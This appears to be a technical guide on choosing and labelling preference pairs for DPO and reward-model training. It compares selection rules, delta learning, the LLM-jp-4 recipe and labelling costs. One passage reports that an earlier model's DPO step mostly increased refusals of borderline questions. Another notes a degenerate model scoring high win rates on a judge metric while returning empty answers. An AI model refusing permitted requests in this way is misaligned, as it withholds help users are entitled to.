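**C and D are the most uncertain pair.** C's lead over D could be anywhere from -0.2 to 2.6, so C's chance of winning is between 45% and 93%. No other pair has such a wide range.

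**A and B are the two likely winners.** Neither C nor D can get the highest draw. A gets it 81% of the time and B gets it the other 19%, so the rule soon picks both.

**DeltaUCB** picks A and D, the pair with the largest plausible gap. That gap is 2.3 - (-1.4) = 3.7, which gives A up to a 98% chance of winning. DRTS would pick the same pair about 80% of the time, and B and D in most other cases.

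DeltaUCB also tries out unfamiliar responses. If C's uncertainty were 1.7, the bottom of its range would be -1.5, below D's, so the rule would pick A and C.

### Results for DPO and reward models

The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, an early version of the open model Tülu 3, on each dataset. They tested the models trained with DPO on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open requests, scored by a judge model). They also trained separate reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2.

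The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is the average difference between the judge's scores (out of 5) for the chosen and rejected responses. The fourth averages the three benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2.

| Rule | Score gap | DPO, all four | DPO, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
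| UltraFeedback | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| Most uncertain | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely winners | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
| *Large Qwen3 against small, no labels* | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO mean and below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise.

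Gains from DPO mostly increase with the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The "two likely winners" rule found excellent responses, with average scores of 4.86 for the chosen one and 4.58 for the rejected one, but a judge's choice between two such responses is often close to arbitrary. UltraFeedback's recipe was no better than random choice because most models in the pool write decent responses, so the best of four is usually not much better than the others.

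The rules' results differ less for reward models than for DPO. The most-uncertain rule, which did worst with DPO, performed about as well as random choice for reward models. The researchers conclude that a reward model needs variety more than large gaps between the two responses.

The figures for DRTS and DeltaUCB are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 12 settings for each rule and kept the one that did best on these same benchmarks, while random choice had no settings to tune. When they reran the two rules with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random choice. But the average reward model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as for random choice. There is therefore good evidence that the rules beat random choice by a large margin for DPO, but only weak evidence that they do so for reward models.

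The DPO result also held on three other sets of prompts, where DRTS gained 0.088 to 0.107 and random choice gained 0.033 to 0.052.

### How much rests on AlpacaEval 2

DRTS beat random choice by 0.081 on the mean of the four benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 56% of that lead and 68% of DeltaUCB's lead over random choice. The starting model scored only 0.083 on AlpacaEval 2, so it had a lot of room to improve, and the benchmark's judge may reward style as well as substance.

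Excluding AlpacaEval 2, DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random choice, mostly because of TruthfulQA. In the five repeated runs, it improved the mathematics score by 0.057, compared with 0.024 for random choice. On IFEval, it gained 0.025 and random choice gained 0.028, so choosing pairs with large gaps gave no advantage in following precise instructions. These rules are unlikely to help much if a team mainly wants a model to obey a format or a word limit.

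A judge model also provided all the training labels so that the researchers could compare many rules. They didn't test human annotators. People would probably make fewer mistakes on pairs with large gaps in quality, but those labels are also easy to predict. In the worked example, the predictor already gives A at least a 91% chance of beating D, so paying a person to confirm it would add little information.

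### How results grow with the number of pairs

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's recipe. A small project could afford the smaller number of pairs but not 60,000.

Using far more prompts brought no further improvement. DRTS gained 0.107 with the 272,000 prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, less than the 0.127 it gained with UltraFeedback's 60,000. The two sets also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt count, but there is no sign that DPO needs hundreds of thousands of pairs.

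Reward models improved more gradually. They needed about 40,000 pairs chosen with the new rules to match a full dataset built without active selection. A project that has 3,000 pairs and plans to train its own reward model would probably benefit from every additional pair.

The training method also affects how much the rule matters. The researchers tried IPO and SimPO as alternatives to DPO. With IPO, random choice gained 0.123 and DRTS gained 0.158. With SimPO, the gains were 0.166 and 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. But random choice needed a large dataset to do this well, while DRTS got close to its best result with far fewer pairs.

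### What thirty responses cost

The researchers used about 600 GPU hours to generate responses, another 600 to have the judge score all of them, and 32 for the predictor and the selection. They scored every response only to compare many selection rules. In normal use, the judge would score two of every 30 responses, which would take about 40 GPU hours.

Random choice also needs only two responses per prompt, so if every response cost the same, generating them would take about 40 hours as well. The totals for about 60,000 prompts would then be:

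| | Generating | Judging | Selecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 hours |
| DRTS | 600 | 40 | 32 | 672 hours |

At that rate, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS would take roughly 55 to 110 hours, about as long as 60,000 random pairs. Active selection therefore gives a better model in similar computing time when a judge model labels the pairs, and it could save 50,000 labels when human annotators do.

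Running a model with 671 billion parameters is a bigger obstacle for most small teams than the GPU hours. A smaller pool also works if it is varied enough:

| Pool used with DRTS | DPO gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

The weak models are essential because they supply the poor responses. With only the 15 largest models, DRTS did worse than choosing at random from the full pool.

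A team could go further and use four models of very different sizes. If a judge model labels the responses, it can score all four and pair the best with the worst without a predictor. The predictor is worth building if there are many candidates or if people do the labelling.

### Delta learning: pairs without labels

The largest DPO gain in the results table came from pairs that nobody had labelled. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues introduced this method in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They argue that DPO can improve a model even if both responses are worse than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

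They showed this with a deliberately trivial goal, getting a small Llama model to write more sections with bold headings. It normally wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses have 3 | 6.1 |

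Imitation training moved the model towards writing three sections. With DPO, the model learned that more sections are better and went far beyond any example, turning almost every word into a heading. The same could happen with an unintended difference between the chosen and rejected responses, such as length, so a team should check for such differences before training.

In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's recipe, which uses responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts but replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected response with one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks, and generating the data took about 6% as much computation as the original.

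Some of these pairs must be mislabelled, since a smaller model sometimes writes the better response. The method still works because the larger model is better on average. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used it too.

Delta learning is the cheapest option in this report so far for a team that wants a generally better model. But a model's size doesn't indicate what the team itself prefers. If the team wants a cooking assistant to give shorter answers and the larger model writes longer ones, delta learning will train the assistant to write longer answers.

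Delta learning also produced by far the worst reward model in the table, with a gain of 0.100 compared with 0.278 for random choice. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. The reward model probably learned to tell the two Qwen models apart, which is of little use for judging other models' responses. Cui and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by mixing model sizes within families. Delta learning also did worse than random choice with IPO and SimPO, so it is safest to use it only with DPO.

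### When random choice does as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new candidates throughout training and a judge model labels some of the pairs. The models had up to 7 billion parameters.

Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it picks the pairs whose rewards differ most under the DPO formula, which derives a reward from the model's own probabilities. So this rule also favors large gaps.

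The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. The same judge had labelled the training pairs.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% |
| General requests | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 61% | 62% |

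The active rule also made each round of labelling and training 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9.

These win rates can be misleading. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which reveals such failures.

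They suggest that active selection may at least make fragile models more stable. On harmlessness, under two of the judges, Gemma lost about 10 to 12 points of accuracy with random choice and almost none with the active rule. But a Llama model trained on general requests with one of those judges lost 9 points with the active rule and gained 1 with random choice. Each average comes from about three runs, so one collapsed run can decide the result.

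### The argument for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. Labels are then most useful on pairs whose winner is still uncertain. If the model already predicts the winner with high confidence, another label on that pair is wasted, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

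Their simpler rule picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = w - |d|$$

Here *d* is the estimated difference in reward and *w* is how far that estimate could be off. In the worked example, *w* is the sum of the two responses' uncertainties. Subtracting the difference in scores from *w* gives 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3 for A and B, 1.4 - 1.2 = 0.2 for C and D, and 0.7 - 3.0 = -2.3 for A and D, the lowest of all six pairs. The rule would therefore label A and B first and A and D, the pair DeltaUCB chooses, last.

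Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than one that always labels the pair with the widest range. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one near-tie with a difference of 0.1. The widest-range rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels. Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, because it stops labelling the easy pairs early. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

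They also tested the rule on Anthropic's preference data with a simple reward model, which learned only a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. When trained on pairs chosen by the rule, the reward model predicted people's choices more accurately than when trained on random pairs or on pairs from four other rules. It was also somewhat better at picking the best of eight new responses, though some of these differences could be chance. They did not train a language model on the pairs, and they call the effect on alignment an open question.

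The proof assumes that annotators can judge the same pair repeatedly and give a fresh answer each time, so enough labels will settle even a near-tie. When a small team labels each pair only once, its label for a near-tie is close to random.

### Differences that could explain the conflict

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | From 30 models of many sizes | From the model being trained | Fixed pairs in a dataset |
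| Source of the estimates | An existing reward model with 20 small networks | The model being trained | A simple reward model |
| What they trained | DPO models and reward models | Online DPO models | Reward models |
| Pairs that did best | Large gaps, for DPO | Usually random | Uncertain winners, often near-ties |

The most important difference between the first two papers is probably their candidate responses. Several samples from one model tend to be similar in quality, so even the largest gap among them may be small. The pool of 15 large models had much the same problem, and DRTS gained almost nothing when it used that pool.

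The reward estimates also differ, because Melikidze and colleagues started with a reward model that already scored good responses highly. In online DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical at first, so the formula gives every response the same reward and can't be used to find a pair with a large gap. The estimates improve during training, but a rule that relies on them may still pick pairs whose rewards differ for reasons that have little to do with quality. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active rule, and its first step changes which prompts the model learns from.

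The case for near-ties conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because a reward model has to rank close responses correctly, while DPO mainly needs pairs that clearly show how the model should change. This fits the results for the 30-model pool, where large gaps helped DPO much more reliably than they helped reward models. The explanation is untested, because none of the three papers compares all of these rules on the same candidates.

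A small project that uses DPO can choose pairs according to where its candidate responses come from. If they come from models of very different strength, the team should favour pairs with large gaps in quality and read some of them to check that the gap concerns the behaviour it wants to change. If they all come from the team's own model, choosing pairs at random is a reasonable default. A team with human annotators can have a judge model label the obvious pairs, which leaves the annotators more time for pairs that depend on the team's own standards.

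## LLM-jp-4: building pairs from the model being trained

A team can get preference pairs with a clear gap in quality from a single model by sampling several responses to each prompt and having a judge model score them all. LLM-jp, a research group based at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, built more than 140,000 pairs for each of two models this way, with no human labels. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara et al., 2026) gives the settings and the full judge prompts, so a small team can use the same method at a smaller scale.

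The two models have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both write out their reasoning before they answer, at low, medium or high effort. LLM-jp first trained them to imitate example answers and then used DPO.

### The recipe

1. The researchers drew most prompts at random from the data for imitation training, which covers chat, instructions, mathematics, code and other tasks in English and Japanese. The only new source was a set of safety-related prompts.
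2. Each model answered each prompt four times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95.
3. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. For safety prompts, it scored safety from 1 to 5 instead.
4. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. If several tied for the highest score, a random draw picked one. If several tied for the lowest, the draw picked up to two, and each formed a pair with the chosen response.
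5. A helpfulness pair stayed only if the chosen response scored at least 7 and led by at least 2 points. A safety pair needed a chosen score of at least 4 and a lead of at least 1.
6. The researchers removed any pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks each token with the probability it has learned. A top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5% of the probability. A lower temperature would make the four responses more alike, so fewer pairs would have a large enough gap.

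The judge writes a short justification before each score. It is instructed to lower the score for repetition but not for brief reasoning, since users can ask for low effort. On the safety scale, 1 and 2 mean that part of the response is unsafe, while 3 can mean that it is safe but not useful. A safe and helpful answer can therefore score higher than a needless refusal, which gives the model some training against excessive caution.

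LLM-jp chose an open judge for legal reasons. It avoids building training data with Claude, Llama or OpenAI's commercial models because of their terms. It also rejects any dataset made with the help of these models, even one with a permissive licence. A team that wants to publish its model could copy this check.

### One prompt through the filters

Suppose someone asks the model why rice sticks to the pan, and its four responses get these invented scores:

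| Response | Score | Tokens in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 180 |
| B | 8 | 320 |
| C | 5 | 150 |
| D | 5 | 290 |

A and B tie for the highest score, and the random draw picks A as the chosen response. C and D tie for the lowest, so both become rejected responses. Both pairs pass the score thresholds, because A has at least 7 points and leads by 3. The pair of A and C is kept because A is 1.2 times as long as C, but the pair of A and D is removed because D is 1.6 times as long as A.

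LLM-jp applies the length filter last, which wastes some prompts. A team with few prompts could check lengths first and keep both pairs, A with C and B with D.

The length filter also can't remove a consistent bias toward longer answers. If the chosen answer is 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every pair, all the pairs pass and the model learns to write longer answers. Comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers before training would show this bias. The filter ignores the reasoning as well, although DPO trains on the reasoning and the answer together.

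The score thresholds remove prompts that the model always answers well and prompts that it always answers badly. Removing the first group loses nothing, but the second may include the failures the team wants to fix. For those prompts, the team could add a response from a stronger model or a person.

### Pair counts and the effect of DPO

The recipe produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Safety pairs make up less than 1% of each set. Higher effort often produced fewer pairs. On a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the smaller model's responses yielded 2,251 pairs at low effort and 478 at high effort. Unless the researchers sampled fewer prompts at high effort, the model probably solved more problems all four times, which left no gap in the scores. Running a few hundred prompts first would show a team how many yield a pair. If a quarter do, 3,000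 pairs take 12,000 prompts and 48,000 responses.

LLM-jp trained each model on its pairs twice, with DPO's β at 0.5. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes values of 0.03 to 0.1 as common. The higher β keeps a model closer to its starting point.

The effect of DPO alone is unknown, because Liu and colleagues report scores only for the finished models. With medium effort, the larger model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation test, compared with 7.33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Shared preferences among OpenAI's models may have raised that score, because GPT-5.4 judged the test, and gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the example answers and scored the DPO responses.

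Limited evidence from the previous generation, LLM-jp-3, suggests that the DPO step mostly taught the model to refuse more. The "instruct3" models were trained further on two datasets that the National Institute of Informatics' *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3* lists as DPO data. The Japanese company ExaWizards compared one of these models with its "instruct2" predecessor for a competition. The safety score rose only from 0.426 to 0.439, while the share of borderline questions that the model answered fell from 71% to 59%. ExaWizards also found the older version more useful. These differences are uncertain because the test sets had only about 50 to 100 questions each.

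### Why the model's own responses should help

When the rejected response is one of the model's own, DPO pushes down something the model really says.

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that shows why this matters. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, DPO moves the model towards:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

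Here π_ref is the starting model, and π_w and π_l are how often a response appears among the chosen responses and among the rejected responses. The ∝ sign means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model writes concise answers 30% of the time, padded ones 69% of the time and emoji-filled ones 1% of the time. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to two invented datasets.

| Type of answer | Before | Own responses: chosen / rejected | After | Other models' responses: chosen / rejected | After |
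|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 30% | 50% / 10% | 79% | 40% / 20% | 30% |
| Padded | 69% | 49% / 89% | 20% | 40% / 20% | 70% |
| Emoji | 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% | 20% / 60% | 0.2% |

Training on pairs built from the model's own responses removes most of its padding, while training on pairs built from other models' responses makes it avoid emoji, which it rarely used. The difference is smaller in practice, because training on one kind of answer also changes how the model writes others.

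### Own, borrowed and mixed responses

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained small models on pairs from several sources, using the same 60,000 prompts. For pairs from a single model, they sampled five responses and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. They also paired one response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B. The table shows win rates against versions of GPT-4, with AlpacaEval's corrected for length.

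| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No DPO* | 12.6% | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemma against Mistral, labelled by the reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always preferred | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.9% |

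Training Llama-2 on its own responses worked much better than training it on any others. For Llama-3.2, Gemma's pairs did slightly better than its own on AlpacaEval and somewhat worse on Arena-Hard, so off-policy data can work about as well. Huang and Goyal point out that Llama-3.2 gave more similar probabilities to the two responses in Gemma's pairs than to the two in its own, while Llama-2 gave more similar probabilities to its own. This fits the idea that pairs work better when the model being trained gives both responses similar probabilities, but two models are too few to confirm it.

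The last row is a form of delta learning, which worked well with two sizes of Qwen. Here it lowered Llama-3.2's AlpacaEval score. The reward model scored Mistral's response higher in about 30% of these pairs, so many labels were probably wrong. Gemma also used more emoji, and the trained models also began using more. A team that tries delta learning should probably take both models from the same family.

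Mixing in a few of the model's own responses can be enough to help. Pan and colleagues took preference data from other models and added pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. When these pairs made up 10% of the total, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. At 20% it was 39.2%. Mathematics improved by one or two points, while TruthfulQA fell by about two. When the chosen responses were poor, the same addition raised the AlpacaEval win rate by less than 2 points.

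Pan and colleagues also kept a fixed set of good chosen responses and sampled new rejected ones from the model throughout training. The resulting model won 37.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 35.8% for a model trained only to imitate the chosen responses. The two models scored within a point on the other benchmarks. This resembles the result for Islamic ethics, where pairs added little once the model had learned from the experts' answers.

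### How far apart the two responses should be

Sampling more responses widens the gap, because the best of many is better and the worst is worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, show that this helps at first and then backfires. They paired the best response with the worst, as LLM-jp does, but used a reward model as the judge. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

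| Responses sampled per prompt | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| *No DPO* | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

With two samples there is only one possible pair, so that row is equivalent to choosing a pair at random. Going from two samples to five gained 13 points. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little benefit from choosing among a model's own responses, but its selection rule relied on the trained model's own estimates of quality. If a separate judge can score every response, picking the best and worst of four or five is a better default than picking at random.

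To find out why 400 samples did worse, Xiao and colleagues kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards.

| Reward of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should be two standard deviations below the mean, which was usually the best position in their tests of four models. For this model, anything from there up to the mean did about equally well, since a one-point difference on AlpacaEval's 805 questions could easily be noise. Results were clearly worse at both extremes. The model learns little from a rejected response that is almost as good as the chosen one. Training loss was lowest with the worst response,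 which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting, where the model learns to recognise abnormally bad responses instead of improving its usual ones.

Because generating 400 samples takes a lot of compute, they suggest using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. This is a poor approximation. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five averages only 1.16σ below the mean and reaches 2σ below it for 11% of prompts. It would take about 27 samples for the lowest to average 2σ below the mean. Using five samples still works, because a rejected response near μ − σ trains the model almost as well.

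Using the best response from a larger sample as the chosen response helps, but slowly. With 400 samples, the best result from this method was 49.1%, which was about 4 points higher than with five samples but required 80 times as much sampling.

Pan and colleagues likewise found that the exact choice of rejected response matters little. They ranked five responses to each prompt, mostly from other models, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations:

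| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Moving the rejected response from worst to second best lowered the score by 3 points, while moving the chosen one from best to second worst lowered it by almost 11. In another test, which kept the chosen responses the same, a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses raised the score by only about 1 point. The researchers conclude that large gaps help mainly because the chosen responses in such pairs tend to be better.

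A good chosen response isn't enough, though. In the 30-model pool, pairs of two excellent responses worked badly with DPO, and Xiao and colleagues' results for μ + 2σ suggest the same.

Huang and Goyal look at how the responses differ as well as how much, because DPO also learns from differences that have nothing to do with quality. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, divides the gap in reward by the total difference:

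$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a standard deviation. The edit distance *e* is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and *p* is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 1.0, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 20, which gives a DCRM of 0.231/321, or 0.00072. A second pair has a larger reward gap of 1.5, but *e* is 600 and *p* is 80, so its DCRM is 0.318/681, or 0.00047, and it ranks below the first pair.

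Across the datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing pairs by DCRM from existing responses also improved the trained models. But DCRM favours short responses because its edit distance counts tokens. It also needs rescaling for a judge that scores from 1 to 10, since the numerator is already 0.45 at a gap of 3 points and can never exceed 0.5.

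LLM-jp-4's choices fit all three papers' results. The minimum score of 7 keeps low-quality responses from being chosen. The minimum gap of 2 removes pairs that are too close, and very bad responses should be rare because the lowest of four samples is on average only about 1σ below the mean. The length filter removes one difference that DCRM would also penalise. None of the papers tested these exact thresholds or models that reason before answering, and all three relied heavily on AlpacaEval.

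### When pairs go stale

Pairs become less useful when the model no longer writes anything like the rejected responses, either because DPO has worked or because the team has switched to a new starting model. LLM-jp ran only one round of DPO, but it built separate data for each of the two models, and its release page, *リリース*, lists another DPO dataset for a later model with 33 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly pairs lose their value. Old pairs are probably still of some use, since Llama-3.2 learned a good deal from responses that Gemma had written.

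A team can check whether it needs a new round by sampling four new responses to each of about 100 prompts and comparing them with the old rejected ones. If the old faults have become rare and new ones have appeared, it needs a new round. If the old faults are still common, more pairs of the same kind may help, or the labels may be too noisy for the model to learn the difference.

The weights in DPO's formula are a second signal. A pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 once the model prefers the chosen response by 3 points of DPO's reward. When most pairs have reached that level, further training on them changes the model little. The pairs that still have a large weight are worth checking for wrong labels.

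For a new round, the team can reuse its prompts, guide and judge instructions, but it needs new responses and labels. If a judge model does the labelling, this mostly takes computing time. Human annotators have to be paid for every new label, so a team that uses them should keep some of its labelling budget for later rounds.

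## The cost of 3,000 labelled pairs, worked three ways

The cost of labels depends mainly on who or what compares the responses. In late 2026, labelling 3,000 ordinary pairs costs about $10 with a cheap judge model, $170 with a strong one, $7,000 with crowd workers and $34,000 with experts. These are estimates, and a team can substitute its own assumptions.

### The two formulas

For human labels, the cost is:

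$$C_{\text{human}} = \frac{N}{s} \times k \times \frac{t}{60} \times w \times (1+f)$$

Here *N* is the number of usable pairs the team wants, *s* is the share of pairs it keeps after its checks, *k* is the number of labels per pair, *t* is the minutes per label, *w* is the hourly pay, and *f* is the platform's fee as a fraction of pay.

For a judge model, it is:

$$C_{\text{judge}} = \frac{N}{s} \times 2 \times \frac{T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

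*T* is the number of tokens the judge reads or writes for one verdict, *p* is the price per million tokens, and the 2 accounts for judging each pair in both orders. If the judge reasons before answering, those reasoning tokens count as output. OpenAI gives the same formula for its charges, with a lower rate for input that its servers have recently processed.

### Pay and token prices in late 2026

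Prolific, where PrivacyAlign found its annotators, requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, companies pay a 42.857% fee on top, while universities and non-profits pay 33.3%.

Older papers often report lower costs from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a fee of 20%, or 40% for tasks that ten or more people complete. The site was probably never as cheap as it looked, because up to 46% of workers in a 2023 study used AI for their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

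Expert pay is harder to estimate. Prolific recommends more than $12 an hour for coding experience or advanced science degrees but doesn't give a specific rate. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so $60 is a reasonable guess for a professional.

For judge models, MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) and Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) give the same Claude prices. Both list Opus 5.5 input at $4 per million tokens. Anthropic's price for cached input confirms this figure, since it is $0.20 per million tokens, or 5% of the normal price. The last column of the table applies the judge formula to 3,000 pairs, under assumptions explained below.

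| Judge model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $173 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $173 |

These prices can change within weeks. On 30 July, OpenAI announced that Luna would cost about 80% less and that Sol's price would stay the same (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Three weeks later it discounted Sol too. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum, lists the old and new prices and says the discount will last until at least 21 November. At the old prices, the job would cost $50 with Luna and $250 with Sol.

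### Three budgets

| Assumption | Crowd workers | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Text to read | A 75-word prompt and two 225-word responses | The same text (700 tokens) and an 800-token guide |
| Work per verdict | 3 minutes | 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict |
| Verdicts per pair | 2, from different people | 2, one in each order |
| Share of pairs kept | 75% | 90% |

Reading 525 words takes a little over two minutes, which leaves just under a minute to choose and write a short reason. The 75% figure assumes that two annotators agree on 78% of pairs and that the team drops the rest, plus another 4% for careless work. The 90% figure assumes that the judge picks a different response in a tenth of pairs when the two responses are swapped, which is typical of the better models in Subramanian's tests.

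To end up with 3,000 pairs, the team has crowd workers label 4,000 pairs twice, which takes 400 hours. At $12 an hour and the company fee, that gives:

$$4000 \times 2 \times \frac{3}{60} \times 12 \times 1.42857 \approx 6857$$

The judge needs 3,333 pairs, or 6,667 verdicts. It reads about 10 million tokens and writes 6.7 million.

| Method | Cost | Per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, two labels per pair | $6,857 | $2.29 |
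| Experts at $60 an hour, two labels per pair | $34,286 | $11.43 |
| Cheap judge (Luna), both orders | $10 | $0.003 |
| Strong judge (Opus 5.5), both orders | $173 | $0.06 |
| Strong judge, with crowd workers auditing 246 pairs | $613 | $0.20 |
| Strong judge, with experts auditing 246 pairs | $2,370 | $0.79 |

A university would pay $6,400 for the crowd labels. The expert figure is based on the same fee and the same three minutes per label, but Prolific sets custom prices for its plan with specialised participants, and an expert who has to look things up will take longer. At six minutes per label, the expert bill doubles to about $68,600.

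Labelling each pair only once would cost about $2,700 and, by the arithmetic in the HelpSteer section, is probably a better use of the money. A team that wants two labels per pair can also save by keeping the pairs on which annotators disagree and paying a third person to settle them. This brings the total to about $5,900, because the team no longer throws away labels it has bought. The final labels are somewhat less reliable, since they include the difficult pairs.

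There is little reason to economise on the judge model. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate judge in Subramanian's tests, and using it instead of the cheapest model adds about $170. Both Claude price guides list a 50% discount for batch processing, which returns results later. That delay is acceptable for a labelling job, and the discount would lower the Opus cost to about $87.

### What the formulas leave out

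Neither formula includes the team's own time for writing the guide, building an annotation page or a judge script, running pilots and reading a sample of the labels. The hours below are guesses for a team doing this for the first time, at a staff cost of $60 an hour.

| | Crowd workers | Strong judge | Strong judge with crowd audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide and gold labels | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
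| Annotation page or judge script | 24 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Pilots and prompt tests | 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Reviewing labels | 24 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
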